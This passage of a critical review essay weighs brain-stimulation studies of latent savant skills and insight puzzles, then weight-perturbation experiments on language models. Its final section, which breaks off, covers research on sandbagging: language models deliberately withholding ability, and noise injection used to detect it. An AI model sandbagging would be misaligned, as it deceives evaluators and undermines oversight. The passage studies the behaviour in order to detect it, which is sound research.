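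This calculation is valid only if the researchers chose the pattern before they saw the results. They probably did choose the rise and fall in advance, because the theory predicts it and the 2003 experiment had a similar timetable. The rule that a guess must be within five is more arbitrary. They could have chosen three or ten, or used the average error, and Snyder does not say when they settled on five. If they had tried ten scoring rules and published the best, the chance of at least one producing a result this good would still be at most about one in 80, so selective scoring would have to be extensive to explain the result by itself.

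The two sessions probably did differ, and the difference may have been in what the volunteers felt. Jarrett reports that the sham made the same noises as the real stimulation but was weak and applied to a different part of the head. Strong pulses near the temple often make muscles in the face and jaw twitch. Volunteers who had both sessions could compare them, and those who guessed which one was real might have concentrated harder for the next 20 guesses and lost interest an hour later. Pulses of equal strength over another region would have been a better control because they would have felt more like the real stimulation.

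Snyder notes that 99% of the guesses were multiples of five. Someone who ignored the screen and named random multiples of five between 50 and 150 would be within five of the right answer about twice in 20 guesses. The woman who had no accurate guesses before the stimulation therefore did slightly worse than chance, and three out of 20 is only slightly better than chance. Ten out of 20 is a good score, but it still means missing by more than five half the time, whereas the twins in Sacks's story were exactly right.

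### Whether concepts get in the way of estimation

To explain the result, Snyder proposes that people automatically group the blobs into meaningful patterns, as they group stars into constellations, and that this makes their estimates less accurate. Suppressing the left anterior temporal lobe would stop the grouping and let the brain estimate from less-processed information.

*Are Animals Autistic Savants?* (Vallortigara et al., 2008), an essay that Snyder co-wrote, raises a difficulty for this idea. It responds to the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who holds that animals have access to raw sensory detail, as autistic savants supposedly do. Snyder and his colleagues found little evidence for her claim. To explain why, they distinguished two ways of assembling detail into a bigger picture. The first is perceptual grouping, in which the visual system automatically joins nearby or aligned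 elements into shapes, before attention or knowledge has any influence. The second happens later, when the person applies concepts learned from experience.

People can see a cluster of blobs as a cluster without using a concept, so much of the grouping in the number experiment was probably automatic. Vallortigara and colleagues associate the perception of such overall patterns with the right hemisphere, in both people and animals. Suppressing concepts in the left hemisphere would presumably leave that grouping in place. It might stop people from seeing a cluster as a dog or a face, but they probably didn't do that often in 1.5 seconds.

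Estimating numbers also depends on the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head. In *rTMS over the intraparietal sulcus disrupts numerosity processing*, Cappelletti, Barth and colleagues (2007) disrupted people's judgements of number by stimulating a groove in this lobe. This is compatible with Snyder's view that the temporal lobe interferes with the estimate rather than making it. Stimulating both areas in the same volunteers would help test his view. If he is correct, they should estimate better after temporal stimulation and worse after parietal stimulation of equal strength, a pattern that increased effort would not produce.

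### Fewer false memories

In the fourth experiment, Jason Gallate, Snyder and two colleagues tested memory with a standard task in which people study lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream". Many people later "remember" seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. The researchers stimulated the left anterior temporal lobe of 14 people between the study period and the memory test. Snyder reports that these people had 36% fewer false memories and that their memory for the words they had seen was intact.

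That second finding rules out the possibility that people simply became more cautious about saying they had seen a word, because they would then have rejected more of the true words as well as the false ones. The result fits the idea that stimulation weakens the general meaning of a list, which produces the false memory. Boggio, Fregni and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Lobe Cortical Electrical Stimulation during the Encoding and Retrieval Phase*, also reported fewer false memories after passing a weak current through the scalp, though Snyder was again among the researchers.

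The experiment supports the claim in the fourth step that stimulation weakens concepts, but not the claim that people then regain the detail. If the volunteers had gained access to detail, they should have recognised more of the words they had seen, and Snyder does not report that they did. Losing the meaning of a list can improve scores without any gain in detail, just as amnesic patients make fewer such errors because of what they have lost.

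The same is true of an experiment on prejudice. In *Noninvasive Brain Stimulation Reduces Prejudice Scores on an Implicit Association Test*, Gallate, Wong and colleagues stimulated the anterior temporal lobes of undergraduates and tested how readily they linked a social group with bad or good words. The scores fell, which is more evidence that learned associations can weaken, but the result has no bearing on the students' drawing ability.

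### Did the pulses suppress their target?

All four experiments assume that low-frequency rTMS temporarily weakens the part of the brain under the coil. Snyder cites experiments that provide direct evidence that it can do this to the anterior temporal lobes. After such stimulation, volunteers became worse at understanding words and pictures, as if they had mild, temporary semantic dementia.

The effect of stimulating this lobe varies. Jung and Lambon Ralph, in *Enhancing vs. inhibiting semantic performance with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, found that it could improve people's grasp of meaning or impair it, depending on the pulse frequency and the task. For some tasks, the effect also depends on which side of the head is stimulated. *Laterality of anterior temporal lobe repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* describes a well-designed test of this, in which volunteers named pictures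 and matched words to them before and after ten minutes of rTMS, with stimulation on the left in one session and on the right in another. They also did similar tasks with numbers, which the researchers did not expect the stimulation to affect. If a volunteer gets worse with pictures but not with numbers, tiredness or distraction is unlikely to be the cause.

A picture-naming test could have shown whether the stimulation had worked on the seven students whose drawings stayed the same, but Snyder does not mention one in his 2009 account. The test might also have supported his hypothesis if the volunteers who had the most trouble naming pictures also improved the most in drawing accuracy.

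There is one later drawing experiment in this tradition by researchers with no connection to Snyder. In *Role of the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in shape recognition*, Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues (2024) stimulated an area farther back in the left temporal lobe, one that helps people select the relevant part of what they know. Eighteen volunteers looked at a geometric design for ten seconds and then drew it from memory. In the control condition, they heard a recording of the stimulator's clicks but received no pulses. Stimulation made drawings of complex designs less accurate but made no significant difference to drawings of simple ones.

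This is the opposite of a released skill. The interviews suggest that interfering with meaning made the drawings worse because most of the volunteers had relied on meaning to draw accurately. Seventeen of the 18 said they had memorised the designs by naming the shapes to themselves. One had thought of a design as the moon shining over a house.

The evidence is weak, however. The published p-value for complex designs was 0.04, but the statistics given with it correspond to about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test, and the researchers seem to have counted each drawing as if it came from a different person. They also expected the pulses to reduce brain activity next to the coil, but the blood oxygen they measured there rose. The experiment stimulated a different area from Snyder's and used a task in which words are helpful, so it does not replicate his. It does show that even researchers who produce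 a "virtual lesion" can be uncertain of its effect.

### A patient tested on both drawing and number

Evidence from brain damage avoids the problem of sham stimulation, and one case links the two skills that Snyder's theory explains best. *Emergence of realism* (Takahata, Saito and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient whose art improved after damage to the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers found that the patient could also judge the number of objects in a display with high accuracy.

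The rival account, based on drive and practice, does not easily explain this combination. A craving to draw would explain better drawings, but people who take up drawing do not normally practise guessing how many dots are on a screen. More accurate perception would explain both. The case is therefore more informative than most reports of new artists, which describe only the skill that brought the patient to a doctor's attention.

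The patient's high score has other possible explanations. Hours of realistic drawing train a person to judge sizes and spacing, which might help with estimating numbers. The patient may also have been good at estimating before the brain injury. Hardly anyone is tested for this beforehand, and some healthy people are much better at it than others, so a single high score after the injury is not evidence of a change.

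Takahata and colleagues also note that most art by patients who improved after this kind of damage is highly realistic, which fits a theory about access to visual detail. But the three professional painters in Chatterjee's study became less realistic after their strokes. The damage in Takahata's case was also in the frontal lobe, not the anterior temporal lobe that Snyder had stimulated. Snyder allows that other networks may be involved. This is reasonable, but a theory that accepts damage in many places is harder to test.

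### Twenty years without a repeat

Snyder asked for independent replication in 2009, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2003 drawing experiment or the 2006 number experiment. Young and colleagues had published their results before then, and Okamoto and colleagues tested something else.

The lack of a replication is surprising, because any laboratory with a stimulator could repeat the number experiment cheaply in a few weeks. If two-thirds of people show the rise and fall, as eight of the 12 did, a new experiment with 12 volunteers would have about a 93% chance of finding the effect at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A true proportion of one half is more realistic, because first reports often exaggerate an effect. The chance would then be about 61%, and doubling the number of volunteers would raise it considerably.

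The best evidence that healthy people have a latent savant skill comes from 12 volunteers in Sydney. After magnetic stimulation, they became better at guessing how many dots were on a screen, and the improvement lasted less than an hour. Perhaps nobody has tried to replicate this result, or perhaps some laboratories tried, found nothing and did not publish, since journals have traditionally been less interested in failed experiments.

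## Electrical stimulation and the solving of insight problems

By 2011 Snyder's laboratory had moved from studying savant skills with magnetic pulses to studying puzzles with a weak electric current (transcranial direct current stimulation, or tDCS). Under the same theory, if learned concepts hide perceptual detail from us, they may hide solutions too, so weakening them should help with insight problems, where experience misleads people. People typically try everything they know, get stuck, and then may see the answer all at once.

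Experimenters can create misleading experience in an hour by having people solve a long run of problems by one method. People then tend to keep trying that method on a problem that needs another, which psychologists call the mental set effect.

### Matchstick arithmetic

Chi and Snyder (2011), in *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, used false equations made of matchsticks in Roman numerals. The task is to make the equation true by moving one stick. An easy example is:

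XI = III + III

Moving one stick of the X turns it into a V, which gives VI = III + III. Someone who has solved many problems like this will look for a numeral to change, which is no help with this one:

III = III + III

The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which makes a second equals sign: III = III = III.

Chi and Snyder gave 60 people 27 practice problems, all solved by turning an X into a V. The participants then had five minutes of real or sham stimulation, followed by two new problems with up to six minutes for each. The harder one required changing a plus sign into an equals sign. Four of the 20 people who had sham stimulation solved it (20%). In a second group of 20, the current was meant to suppress the left anterior temporal lobe and excite the right one, and 12 people solved it (60%). A third group of 20 had the reverse arrangement, and five solved it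 (25%), about the same as in the sham group.

The reverse arrangement is a better control than the sham coil in the earlier experiments, because current in either direction should produce much the same tingling. But the evidence that direction matters is weaker than it looks. Comparing the 12 solvers with the five gives a *p*-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the easier test problem, 85% succeeded with the favoured arrangement and 45% with the sham, but the success rate with the reverse arrangement did not differ significantly from either.

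The main result is also fragile. The two-tailed *p*-value for 12 solvers against four is 0.022 (the abstract gives the one-tailed value, 0.011). If one fewer person had solved the problem with real stimulation and one more with the sham, the two-tailed value would have been 0.11.

Chi and Snyder had good reason to expect some effect. They cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues in which 82% of patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe solved the harder type of problem, compared with 43% of healthy people. But that damage was not in the temporal lobe. In *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2017), Di Bernardi Luft, Zioga and colleagues tried to suppress part of the left frontal lobe in healthy people. The participants became more likely to solve matchstick problems that required them to drop a learned rule.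 The frontal lobes help people apply rules, so both results may have more to do with the control of habits than with the concepts in Snyder's theory.

### Nine dots and four lines

In 2012 Chi and Snyder tried a much harder puzzle. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the task is to join them all with four straight lines without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Most people assume the lines must stay inside the square, which makes the puzzle impossible. One solution starts at the bottom left dot and goes up through the left column to a point one space above it. The second line runs diagonally down to the right, through the top middle and right middle dots, and ends one space to the right of the bottom row. The third goes back along the bottom row to the start, and the fourth runs diagonally up through the centre to the top right dot.

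Almost nobody solves this puzzle in the laboratory, even with hints and extra time. In the main experiment, five of the 11 people who had ten minutes of real stimulation solved it, compared with none of the 11 in the sham group. The Creativity Post's *Brain Stimulation Makes the 'Impossible Problem' Solvable* reports that Chi and Snyder also pooled results from several studies over eight months. In the pooled results, 14 of 33 people solved the puzzle with real stimulation and none of 29 did without it. Chi and Snyder calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was less than one in a billion.

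That figure is far too small. A standard comparison of 14 out of 33 with none out of 29 gives about one in 30,000. To get below one in a billion, you have to assume you already know how rarely people solve the puzzle unaided. If the true rate were 5%, for example, the chance of at least 14 solvers among 33 people would be about one in five billion. Chi and Snyder may have reasoned this way, given the long record of failure on this puzzle. But the rate varies with the people tested and the time allowed, which is why an experiment needs a control group.

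The blog NeuroChambers (2012) criticized the study soon after it appeared. It objected that the main result, *p* = 0.018, came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. This matters little, because the two-tailed value is about 0.035. A more serious objection was that the results included 11 extra participants without any detail of how Chi and Snyder had tested them. Researchers who can decide when to add people can also, without meaning to, stop when the results look good. The blog also noted that the study had no control task, so the current might simply have made people more alert.

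Chi and Snyder also described a man whom they had excluded because of a childhood head injury. He asked to try the puzzle anyway and solved it, and his medical report recorded a fracture of the left temporal bone. Because he asked to try it, he may have been unusually good at puzzles or may have seen this one before. The fracture also doesn't show that the brain beneath it had stopped suppressing anything.

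### Two failures to repeat the nine-dot result

A replication took 14 years to appear. Aycicegi-Dinn, Göral and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and the 9-dot problem*, used the same electrode arrangement. In their first study, one of 24 people solved the puzzle with real stimulation and one of 26 with sham stimulation. In their second study, which followed the original procedure more closely, two of 13 people in each group solved it.

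Together, three of 37 people solved the puzzle with real stimulation and three of 39 without, or 8% in both cases. If stimulation enabled 42% of people to solve it, as the pooled Sydney figures suggest, the chance of finding three or fewer solvers among 37 would be about one in 200,000. Even if the true rate were only 25%, the chance would be below 1%. A small benefit is still possible, but the large one that made the original study famous is very unlikely to be real.

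### A null result and a positive one

*Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* (Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues, 2017) seems to be the closest attempt to repeat the 2011 matchstick experiment. It recruited 66 people in Japan, each of whom had real stimulation on one day and sham on another, serving as their own control. In about half the participants, the current was meant to excite the right temporal lobe and suppress the left. In the others, the second electrode was on the left cheek, so the current had almost no effect on the left side of the brain.

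These matchstick equations used ordinary digits. Some required changing a sign. For example, 3 − 8 = 5 becomes 3 = 8 − 5 if a stick moves from the equals sign to the minus sign. Only three of the 57 people in this part of the analysis solved such a problem. All three did so during real stimulation, but if stimulation made no difference, all three solutions would still fall in the same session one time in four. Aihara and colleagues rightly call this part inconclusive. The problems may have been too hard to solve in the four minutes allowed, and most of the practice took place at least a day earlier, so the misleading habit may have faded.

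Their word puzzles are more informative. Participants saw three Japanese characters and had to find a fourth that formed a word or phrase with each, while a misleading character drew them towards wrong answers. They solved an average of 7.3 problems with both temporal lobes stimulated, against 7.8 with the sham. When only the right lobe was stimulated, the stimulation and sham averages were almost identical, at about 7.1.

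In *TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving*, Salvi, Beeman and colleagues (2020) used similar puzzles in English and did find an effect. For example, the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" is "apple". They analysed 109 people, each of whom received stimulation of the right temporal lobe, stimulation of the left frontal lobe, or sham stimulation. Each person attempted 40 problems before the stimulation, 40 during it and 40 afterwards. A ring of small electrodes kept the current closer to its target than large sponge pads do.

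The share of problems solved rose from 38.1% to 45.6% in the group given right temporal stimulation, while the sham group barely changed (36.1% to 36.9%). The difference between those gains is fewer than three problems out of 40. The frontal group also improved, from 35.3% to 39.6%, so the advantage of right temporal over frontal stimulation was even smaller. The experimenter who gave the instructions and scored the answers did not know who was getting real current, which makes the result more credible.

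The table compares these experiments. "Suppressed" and "excited" describe what the researchers intended the current to do.

| Experiment | Left temporal lobe | Right temporal lobe | Solved with real current | Solved with sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, harder matchstick problem | Suppressed | Excited | 12 of 20 people | 4 of 20 people |
| Sydney, nine dots (main experiment) | Suppressed | Excited | 5 of 11 people | 0 of 11 people |
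| Nine-dot replications, combined | Suppressed | Excited | 3 of 37 people | 3 of 39 people |
| Japan, word puzzles, both lobes | Suppressed | Excited | 7.3 problems | 7.8 problems |
| Japan, word puzzles, right lobe only | Unaffected | Excited | 7.1 problems | 7.1 problems |
| English word puzzles | Not targeted | Excited | 45.6% of problems | 36.9% of problems |

The nine-dot results plainly conflict, since the puzzle and electrode placement were the same. The results from the two sets of word puzzles conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues found an improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is within the range compatible with the Japanese results for the right lobe alone, from a loss of 0.51 to a gain of 0.48. Salvi and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to large pads that spread the current widely. They may be right, but Chi and Snyder's successful study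 in Sydney used pads of the same size, so the objection applies equally to that study.

Even if the positive result for English word puzzles is correct, it does little to support Snyder's theory, because the experiment was designed to excite the right temporal lobe, not to inhibit the left. The puzzles also depend on knowing which words go together, so weakening a person's grasp of concepts should make them harder. Chi and Snyder had acknowledged that the improvement they found might come entirely from exciting the right side.

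Lezama, Gómez-Ariza and Bajo (2024), in *Dissociating Semantic Integration and Inhibitory Control in the Remote Associates Test*, tested the left lobe more directly and found that exciting it reduced correct answers on ordinary word puzzles of this kind. We would expect this if activity there interferes with solving them. But exciting the lobe could also have disrupted useful work it was doing, and the experiment does not show that suppressing it would help.

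### How much tDCS can do

Little of the current reaches the brain, which is one reason to doubt all of these results, including the null ones. In 2018 György Buzsáki's group reported from measurements on human cadavers that skin and skull divert about three-quarters of it. The rest shifts the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane by a few tenths of a millivolt at most, whereas a resting cell typically needs a shift of ten millivolts or more to fire. Such a small shift could still affect cells that are already close to firing, so an effect is possible, but it is surprising that ten minutes of stimulation could raise success on a notoriously difficult puzzle from zero to over 40%.

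The current also spreads. The pads in Sydney covered 35 square centimetres each, and when Aihara and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, the electric field extended across much of both temporal lobes. Stimulation meant to suppress brain activity also doesn't do so reliably. Chi and Snyder note that it may have the opposite effect in 10 to 20% of people, and experiments on thinking show the expected loss of function less consistently than experiments on movement.

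Small groups also make the results less reliable. The studies of creativity listed in *Promoting Creativity Through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS). A Critical Review* (Lucchiari, Sala and Vanutelli, 2018) had between eight and 72 participants, often divided among several groups. When the outcome is whether each person solves a single puzzle, a few lucky solvers can produce a large difference between groups. Salvi improved on this by giving each person 120 problems.

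Researchers have also had trouble replicating tDCS effects outside creativity. Arar, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) ran a rigorous trial to confirm an earlier benefit for memory but did not find it (*Prefrontal tDCS fails to modulate memory retrieval in younger and older adults*). Yuan, Lametti and colleagues preregistered their study and tested 90 people, but did not replicate a reported benefit for learning to adjust one's speech (*Failure to replicate enhancement of speech adaptation using tDCS*).

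Pooled results on creativity support the technique more than they support Snyder's use of it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combined 32 studies with 1,538 participants. Stimulation meant to excite a region produced a small improvement, and stimulation meant to suppress one produced none. *The cognitive and neural bases of creative thought* (Chan, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 152 studies of creativity and related abilities, and found that creativity improved only when stimulation excited the side of the left frontal lobe. If the healthy brain inhibits creative ability, suppression should be more promising than excitation. However, about 78% of the results in that review came from stimulation of the frontal lobes, so it provides much less evidence about the temporal lobes.

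### What solving a puzzle would show

If a large, careful experiment confirmed the matchstick result, it would show that electrical current can loosen a habit of thought. The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich, quoted in National Geographic's *Can electrical jolts to the brain produce eureka moments*, objected that the finding "can't be generalized, at all, to insight as a whole". Extending it to savant skills would be an even bigger step.

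Every participant could already move a matchstick and read a plus sign, and a fifth of the sham group solved the harder problem without stimulation. The others failed largely because of a habit that the experimenters had given them that day with 27 practice problems. In Snyder's theory, by contrast, the healthy brain suppresses savant skills for a lifetime. The nine-dot puzzle is a little closer to the theory, because people already hold the misleading assumption when they arrive. But people can learn its solution from a minute's explanation, which would not teach them to draw a city from memory.

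Researchers also cannot reuse the same puzzle for the reversal test, because a person who has solved the nine-dot puzzle will still know the solution the next day. They would need new, equally difficult problems to see whether the improvement wore off.

Loosening a habit can also make people worse at solving problems. Chi and Snyder cite a study in which patients who had lost part of the left temporal lobe tended to abandon a hypothesis even after learning that it was correct. That tendency would help with a trick question but hinder people on most others. Future experiments could test for this drawback by mixing problems that the practised method solves with problems that it does not. If stimulation weakens the habit, people should do better on the unfamiliar problems and worse on the familiar ones. If they improve on both, they are probably just more alert.

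## What random changes to a language model's weights reveal

Experiments on language models avoid two problems with experiments on people. A volunteer who has solved the nine-dot puzzle remembers the solution, and a patient who takes up painting after a stroke also gets practice. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. After training, the weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so the model doesn't learn from answering test questions.

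Researchers can therefore copy a model, add small random numbers to the copy's weights, and give both versions the same test. This is called weight perturbation. The copy gets no training after the change, so practice can't explain a better score, and premise 3 holds by design. The researchers also know how the model performed before the change, and they can run the reversal test by restoring the original weights.

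The analogy with brain damage is imperfect because an injury destroys cells, whereas adding random numbers to a model's weights increases some and decreases others. Random changes therefore don't fit premise 4, which assumes that the change only takes things away. But random numbers contain no information about arithmetic, so if adding them makes a model better at arithmetic, the model must already have had most of what it needed.

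### How often noise helps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often such noise improves a model. They defined a quantity called solution density:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the full list of the model's weights, and s is the model's score on a test. The list ε contains one small random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. δ(m) is the probability that a randomly altered copy, or variant, scores at least m higher than the original.

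Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, making 500 variants of each by randomly changing its weights. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, none of the smallest model's variants matched or beat the original, but 64% of the largest model's variants did. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, the share that matched or beat the original rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. The share that beat the original by a clear margin also grew with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that a large model is surrounded by a "thicket" of better versions of itself.

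If noise changed which questions a model gets right but left it no better or worse overall, about half of the variants would match or beat the original. Most of the rise from 0% to 64% could therefore mean only that noise does less harm to large models. The part above 50% suggests some improvement, unless the original happened to score a little below its usual level on that test.

Noise does not help an untrained network. In a much simpler experiment, Gan and Isola used small networks that predict how a curve continues. They made 1,000 variants of an untrained network, and none continued a straight line well. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the variants continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. A network trained only on lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it. Noise seems to bring out what a network has learned but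 does not reliably apply, much as removing the water tube revealed knowledge only in mice that had already been trained.

### Specialists or luck

A savant skill is narrow, and Gan and Isola report that improvements from noise are narrow too. They ranked 500 variants on seven tasks, including maths, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order and classifying chemical reactions. They then calculated:

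D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on different tasks)

D would be 0 if the same variants ranked highest on every task, and 1 if a variant's rank on one task did not predict its rank on another. D rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the variants are specialists that gain on one task and lose on others.

But chance alone would also give a D of about 1, because if all the variants were equally good, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated. In small models, noise does serious damage, and a badly damaged variant does badly on every task, which keeps D low. D would therefore rise with model size even if the large models had no specialist variants. A real trade-off, in which variants good at one task are usually bad at the others, would push D above 1, to a maximum of 1.17 for seven tasks.

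A simple check would be to split each task's questions in half. A variant that is truly better at chemistry should rank high on both halves, while a lucky one should rank high on only one.

### Fifty variants and a vote

Gan and Isola also used the variants to build a better system, in four steps:

1. Make 5,000 variants of a model, each with different random numbers.
2. Score each variant on 200 questions from the task.
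3. Keep the 50 with the highest scores.
4. Put each new question to all 50 and take the most common answer.

The method raised the Countdown score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, from 10.8% to 63.6%, and the GSM8K score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 79.8% to 87.1%. In most of the settings Gan and Isola tried, it did about as well as standard post-training with the same amount of computing, or better, although it gave 50 answers per question where the standard methods usually gave one.

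Much of the gain comes from the vote. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) report that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights originally scored 43.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The best single variant scored 48.5%, while the 50 voters together scored 59.7%, so even the best variant achieved only about a third of the improvement on its own.

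Voting can help even if no variant is better than the original. Suppose each variant has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and at most a 10% chance of giving any particular wrong answer. A single variant will probably be wrong. But among 50 variants, about 20 will give the right answer and at most about five will give any particular wrong one, so the most common answer will almost certainly be right.

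The selection step could have added very little to what the system can do. There are about 2^400 ways to choose 50 variants from 5,000, so the choice can convey at most about 400 bits, the equivalent of 50 characters of text. That is enough to specify an answer format but far too little to supply the ability to do arithmetic. Almost all of the voters' arithmetic ability must therefore come from the original weights. No human case offers such direct evidence that the necessary knowledge was already there, but this evidence does not show that anything was suppressing it.

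### Corrected format and newly solved problems

A model can score higher on GSM8K without reasoning better, because a strict marking program accepts a correct number only if it comes after a particular tag. Gan and Isola therefore checked where the improvement came from, using the 3-billion-weight Qwen model and 1,319 test questions.

The 50 voters got 86.7% of the questions right. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model's answer had the right number but was marked wrong because of its format. On another 12.3%, the voters corrected a wrong answer. They also got 0.7% wrong that the original model had got right. Format corrections therefore account for about three-fifths of the new marks.

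The same distinction between style and skill matters in Snyder's 2003 drawing experiment, because the drawings may have changed only in style after magnetic stimulation. A looser or more detailed style might impress a viewer even if the student's control of line and proportion was no better. Researchers can separate style from skill on GSM8K because every question has one correct number, but they can't score a drawing of a dog from memory that way.

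Even the 12.3% may not reflect new skill. The original model got these questions wrong in one attempt, but it might have got many of them right in another. To find out, researchers need to have the original model answer each question many times.

### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, did this as part of a broader reply to Gan and Isola. They first reproduced the gains, then changed less and less of the model to see when the gains disappeared. Adding noise to one of the model's many layers produced much of the improvement, and they then stopped changing the weights altogether.

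Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random number, or bias, to each token's score. Each variant had its own set of biases and used them for every token of every answer, so one variant might be slightly more likely to write "so" instead of "therefore" throughout. Selection and voting worked as before.

On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Altering the weights reached only 74.7% with the same number of variants, 1,000, but 80.7% with 5,000, so the first comparison makes the output biases look better than they are. In a fairer comparison, Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 variants for each method. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and the output biases did better in three and worse in three.

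The table shows the results of that comparison for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, as percentages of questions answered correctly. For the last column, the unchanged model answered each question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common answer was taken as its final answer.

| Task | Original, one answer | Altered weights, vote | Output biases, vote | Unchanged model, vote |
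|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Olympiad maths | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| Programming | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Story ordering | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

For this model, voting alone produces most of the gain. The unchanged model could already solve most of the extra problems, but not every time. Gan and Isola had found that voting without noise raised the same model's Countdown score only from 64.8% to 66.8%, so the two groups' results conflict sharply. The groups may have allowed different amounts of randomness in the model's answers, which affects how much voting can help.

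The original model scores 51.0% on MATH-500 in the table but 63.3% in the earlier comparison. The main difference is that Dufour and colleagues allowed answers twice as long in the earlier comparison. The extra room to finish its working raised the model's score by about 12 points, without noise, selection or voting.

Weaker models gain more from selection. On Countdown, the unchanged Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 24.9% by voting, compared with 33.2% for selected variants with altered weights and 40.4% for selected output biases. Voting can't help much when the right answer is rarely the most common one, so the choice of which variants vote matters more.

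Selection can also favor changes that raise a model's score without improving its ability. In the chemistry task, the model sorts reactions into ten classes, and the most common class makes up 31.9% of the test. Altering the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its score from 7.0% to 31.9%, exactly what it would get by naming the most common class every time. The increase almost certainly doesn't reflect any improvement in chemistry.

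It makes sense that two different interventions have similar effects, because changing a model's weights can alter its answer only by altering its token scores. Dufour and colleagues used a simple linear approximation to predict how weight noise would change those scores. When the noise changed which token scored highest, the approximation predicted the new top token 89.7% of the time.

These experiments show that the gains do not require hidden specialists in the surrounding weights. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists might still exist, and that models with more than 7 billion weights might benefit from weight noise in ways that output biases cannot reproduce.

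### How good the best of 1,000 looks by luck

If researchers score many variants and report the best one, its score will be misleading even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose there are 1,000 variants, each with a 60% chance of getting any question right, and a test has 200 questions. The average score will be 60%, but luck will spread the scores around it with a standard deviation of:

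√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.0346, or about 3.5 percentage points

The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

3.24 × 3.46 = 11.2 points

The best variant will therefore score about 71% and seem 11 points better than the rest. On 200 new questions, its expected score is again 60%. Choosing from 5,000 variants would raise the apparent advantage to nearly 13 points.

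In practice the effect is often smaller, because some questions are so easy or so hard that every variant gets the same result. Suppose all the variants get the same 100 of the 200 questions right and the same 60 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other 40. The average score is still 60%, but luck affects only 40 questions, so the best of 1,000 variants will score about 5 points above average.

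Cendra and colleagues found an effect of this size. They tested 1,000 variants of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on MATH-500 and picked the best. It scored 63.3% on the questions used to pick it, compared with 58.0% for the original model. On new, harder questions, it scored 39.8% and the original scored 41.0%, so the apparent gain of 5.3 points had disappeared. In a similar test by Dufour and colleagues on Countdown, the best variant of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on new ones.

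Dufour and colleagues also compared selected variants with variants picked at random. On 200 new Countdown questions, the selected variants averaged 69.7%, the random ones 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. Selection hardly improved the individual variants, but the noise gave a small benefit on average.

Sometimes a single variant is better than the original model. On GSM8K, the best of 1,000 variants of the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights beat the original by 7.3 points on the questions used to select it and by 4.6 on new ones. Cendra and colleagues used earlier scores to guide their search, instead of guessing at random, and found a variant of the 3-billion-weight model that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original. This is the strongest evidence here that a much better single model can exist close to the original weights, although some of the gain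 could come from fixing the format of answers. The result was also exceptional, since the average across ten searches was 19.7% and later searches did not find that region of weights again.

Gan and Isola tested their 50 voting model variants on questions they had not used to select them, so lucky scores during selection do not explain their main results. A similar problem arises when only the most striking human cases reach a registry, but researchers can retest a model variant on new questions the same day.

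### Noise as a test for withheld ability

Nobody had deliberately made the original model perform badly in any of these experiments. Gan and Isola considered whether their models might still have been sandbagging (withholding an ability). They thought not, mainly because noise also helped OLMo-3-7B, a base model whose public training data and methods include nothing intended to make it underperform.

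Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, had given the first demonstration that noise can restore performance that a model has been made to withhold. They started with models whose normal scores they knew, and compared each one in its normal state with a version that was withholding its ability. They added increasing amounts of noise to the weights and calculated an improvement ratio:

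improvement ratio = (highest score at any noise level) ÷ (score without noise)

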